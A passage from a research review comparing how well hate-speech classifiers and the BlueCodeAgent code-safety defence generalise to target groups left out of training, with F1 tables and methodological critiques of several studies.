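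Transfer between race and religion was better, perhaps because people who post hate speech often treat Muslims and Arabs as one group, and attack Jews in both religious and racial terms. Other transfers are harder because the vocabulary differs. The most distinctive words in hate against Jews include "oven" and "gas", while those in hate against LGBTQ+ people include "bathroom", so learning the first two words doesn't help a classifier recognise the third.

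The social power of the targeted group mattered less than the type of identity. Classifiers trained on hate against marginalised groups lost relatively little when tested on hate against white people, men and Christians. This would be expected if type matters most, because the training and test data both included race, gender and religion. The training set for marginalised groups was also 21 times as large as the one for dominant groups, which may have helped. In a further test, removing hate against dominant groups improved results on two of seven datasets, but so did removing hate against a comparison set of other groups.

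Two sampling details could have affected the scores in opposite directions. Yoder and colleagues used some hateful posts twice to fill out small groups. If they did so before dividing the posts into training and test sets, identical copies in both sets could have raised the scores on familiar groups. Posts about Asian women counted towards both Asian people and women, so some tests on "other" groups included familiar material.

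These results also come from an all-pairs matrix, in which each model is trained on one group and tested on another. A real moderation system would be trained on many groups, so it would probably lose less F1 on a new group than these models did.

### Smaller drops in more controlled tests

Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, used a single dataset and discarded every post aimed at more than one type of group. They trained a small neural network to label posts as normal, offensive or hateful. These are its F1 scores, averaged over the three labels:

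| Trained on posts about | Tested on race | Tested on religion | Tested on sexual orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Religion | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The networks averaged 0.483 on the groups they were trained on and 0.450 on the others, a drop of only 0.033. However, the network trained on race did better on religion than the network trained on religion, and better on sexual orientation than the network trained on sexual orientation. The likely reason is the amount of data, since the number of posts with a given label ranged from 170 to 1,424 across the three groups. A network trained on too few examples of a group scores poorly even on that group, which makes the drop on other groups look small.

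In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022) collected 20,000 tweets on each of five topics: religion, gender, race, politics and sports. In English, models tested on a topic they hadn't trained on scored, on average, 96% as high as models that had trained on it. The figure for Turkish was 92%.

The measures differ, which may partly explain why these percentages look much better than Yoder and colleagues' results. About two thirds of the English tweets were neither hateful nor offensive, and only 7% were hateful. Toraman and colleagues' main results weight the F1 for each label by how common it is. If the scores here are weighted the same way, a model that labelled every English tweet normal would still reach over 60% of the usual score. A large drop on hateful tweets could therefore have little effect on the average. The topics also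 came from keyword searches, so a tweet about religion didn't necessarily attack a religious group.

The cleanest comparison comes from Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *DoDo Learning*. They collected tweets sent to male and female footballers and members of parliament (MPs), with 3,000 training tweets for each of the four combinations. A language model labelled tweets as positive, neutral, critical or abusive. Because the training sets were equal and the test tweets stayed the same, the published F1 scores give matched gaps:

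| Test tweets sent to | Trained on this group | Trained on the other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.722 | 0.724 (men) | −0.002 |
| Men | 0.718 | 0.690 (women) | 0.028 |
| MPs | 0.682 | 0.576 (footballers) | 0.106 |
| Footballers | 0.654 | 0.560 (MPs) | 0.094 |

The target's profession mattered far more than their gender. This doesn't contradict Yoder and colleagues, because the abuse didn't have to concern the target's identity. For example, an insult about a missed penalty could apply equally to a male or female player, but not to an MP.

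Williams and colleagues also left out each of the four combinations in turn while keeping the total at 3,000 training tweets. F1 on the full test set changed by at most 0.007. But three quarters of that test set came from combinations still in the training data, so F1 on the missing combination could have dropped more. When they adapted a model to a new combination, as few as 125 tweets usually improved it notably, and adding more than 500 seldom helped much.

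### Why biased requests for code are different

BlueCodeAgent kept most of its improvement on biased requests when its knowledge base lacked the tested group, gaining 0.20 in F1 compared with 0.25 for seen groups. This gap is much smaller than the one in hate speech, possibly because the tasks differ in several ways.

The unsafe requests are more uniform than the hate speech. Guo and colleagues generated them by combining groups with situations, so many are for a program that ranks, scores or selects people by some personal attribute. Replacing ethnicity with religion in a request to rank job candidates leaves the unfair part unchanged. Hate speech against a new group may use different stereotypes and slurs as well as a different group name.

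BlueCodeAgent's safe examples are also easier to recognise because they are all ordinary programming exercises that rarely mention personal attributes. A defence could score well by refusing any request to sort people by an attribute, without judging whether the sorting is unfair. In Yoder and colleagues' data, safe posts could be about the same group as hateful ones, so mentioning the group was a weaker sign of hate speech.

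BlueCodeAgent's base models are also much larger than DistilBERT and probably learned about many kinds of discrimination in pretraining, so we can't attribute the small gap to the task alone. Running a similar language model on both tasks, with equally difficult safe examples, would help separate these explanations.

Suitable safe requests would use the same attributes for legitimate purposes. One might ask for a program that compares pay by ethnicity to help an auditor find discrimination, and another for a program that checks a customer's age before an alcohol sale. If BlueCodeAgent allowed these requests but still refused unfair ones about withheld groups, that would be good evidence that it had learned to recognise unfair treatment.

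Closely related examples may also help more with some groups than with others. In Guo and colleagues' comparison of knowledge categories, a category's similarity to the tested group had almost no correlation with F1 for sexual orientation (r = 0.08) but mattered more for workclass.

If that difference is more than chance, it may be because a request to score people by type of job could look like routine data processing, so a related example helps the model recognise the problem. Discrimination by sexual orientation is probably easier to recognise without help, so an example would add little. The comparison has no seen condition, so it doesn't measure how much better BlueCodeAgent would do with examples of the tested group itself.

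### Newer models and new targets

Calabrese and colleagues also built a test with targets missing from their synthetic training posts, such as pregnant women, veterans, Mongolians and Ukrainians. They trained Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in two ways, to identify the type of hate in a post, if any. When trained only on synthetic posts, the models averaged an F1 of 52.5% for new targets with familiar insults or threats, 53.9% for familiar targets with new insults or threats, and 51.9% when both were new.

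New targets were therefore about as difficult as new ways of attacking familiar ones. The test has no matching set with both familiar targets and familiar ways of attacking them, so it can't measure how much either change lowered performance. An expert also found only about 76% of a sample of the labels to be correct. The models' pretraining data almost certainly included text about all these groups.

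More recent results come from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, who tested commercial and open models on six topics of hate that emerged after most existing datasets were collected. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 540 synthetic examples covering the same topics. The table gives F1 in per cent:

| Topic | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the topics |
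|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Asian hate | 81.9 | 85.5 | 67.0 | 83.8 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 71.6 | 81.5 | 65.2 | 77.9 |
| Ageism | 40.8 | 52.1 | 49.8 | 68.5 |
| Vaccines | 34.5 | 54.7 | 59.9 | 73.0 |
| Masks | 29.8 | 39.0 | 58.4 | 70.4 |
| Capitol riot | 27.1 | 57.9 | 55.0 | 73.7 |
| Overall | 58.8 | 69.8 | 61.0 | 76.7 |

The commercial models' low scores may reflect the definition of hate speech more than an inability to handle new targets. When Zhang and colleagues had models label their own training data, the prompt defined hate speech by race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or origin. Race and origin cover the first two topics in the table, where the commercial models did well. The definition does not cover age, vaccination, masks or the Capitol riot. If the commercial models received the same prompt in this test, they would have applied it correctly by answering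 "no" to an attack on old people. Repeating the test with age added to the definition would show whether the definition explains the low scores for ageism.

The individual scores also need some caution. Zhang and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 3% of ageist hate, which would keep its F1 on hateful posts below 6%, but their table lists an F1 of 34.7%. Either one of these figures is wrong or the table uses a different kind of F1.

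Training on a few hundred examples improved Llama's result from 61.0% to 76.7%. The training covered all six topics, so this doesn't test performance on unseen targets. The improvement also combines the effect of learning about these topics with the effect of any training in hate speech detection. A control version trained on 540 examples of older topics would separate the two.

*PersonaHate* also compares training on one group with training on many, but this isn't a held-out test because both training sets include the tested group. For 12 groups, a small Qwen model had an average F1 of 55.6% after training on about 2,000 examples of the tested group alone, and 79.9% after training on 67,000 examples of 34 groups. Zhang and colleagues conclude that knowledge of other groups helps, but the improvement may also come from the second model having over 30 times as much data.

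The experiments with a fixed amount of data are better evidence. With 10,000 examples, training on 34 groups instead of five raised average F1 on four outside benchmarks, by 6.7 points according to the paper's text but 2.3 according to its table. This gain could still come from covering more of the groups that appear in the benchmarks, rather than from transfer to groups missing from training.

The same dataset would allow a proper test because it has nearly equal numbers of examples for all 34 groups. Researchers could train a model on 33 groups, test it on the missing one, and compare its performance with that of a model trained on the same number of examples from all 34. They could then withhold every group of one type, such as all religions. Yoder and colleagues' results suggest that performance would drop more in the second test.
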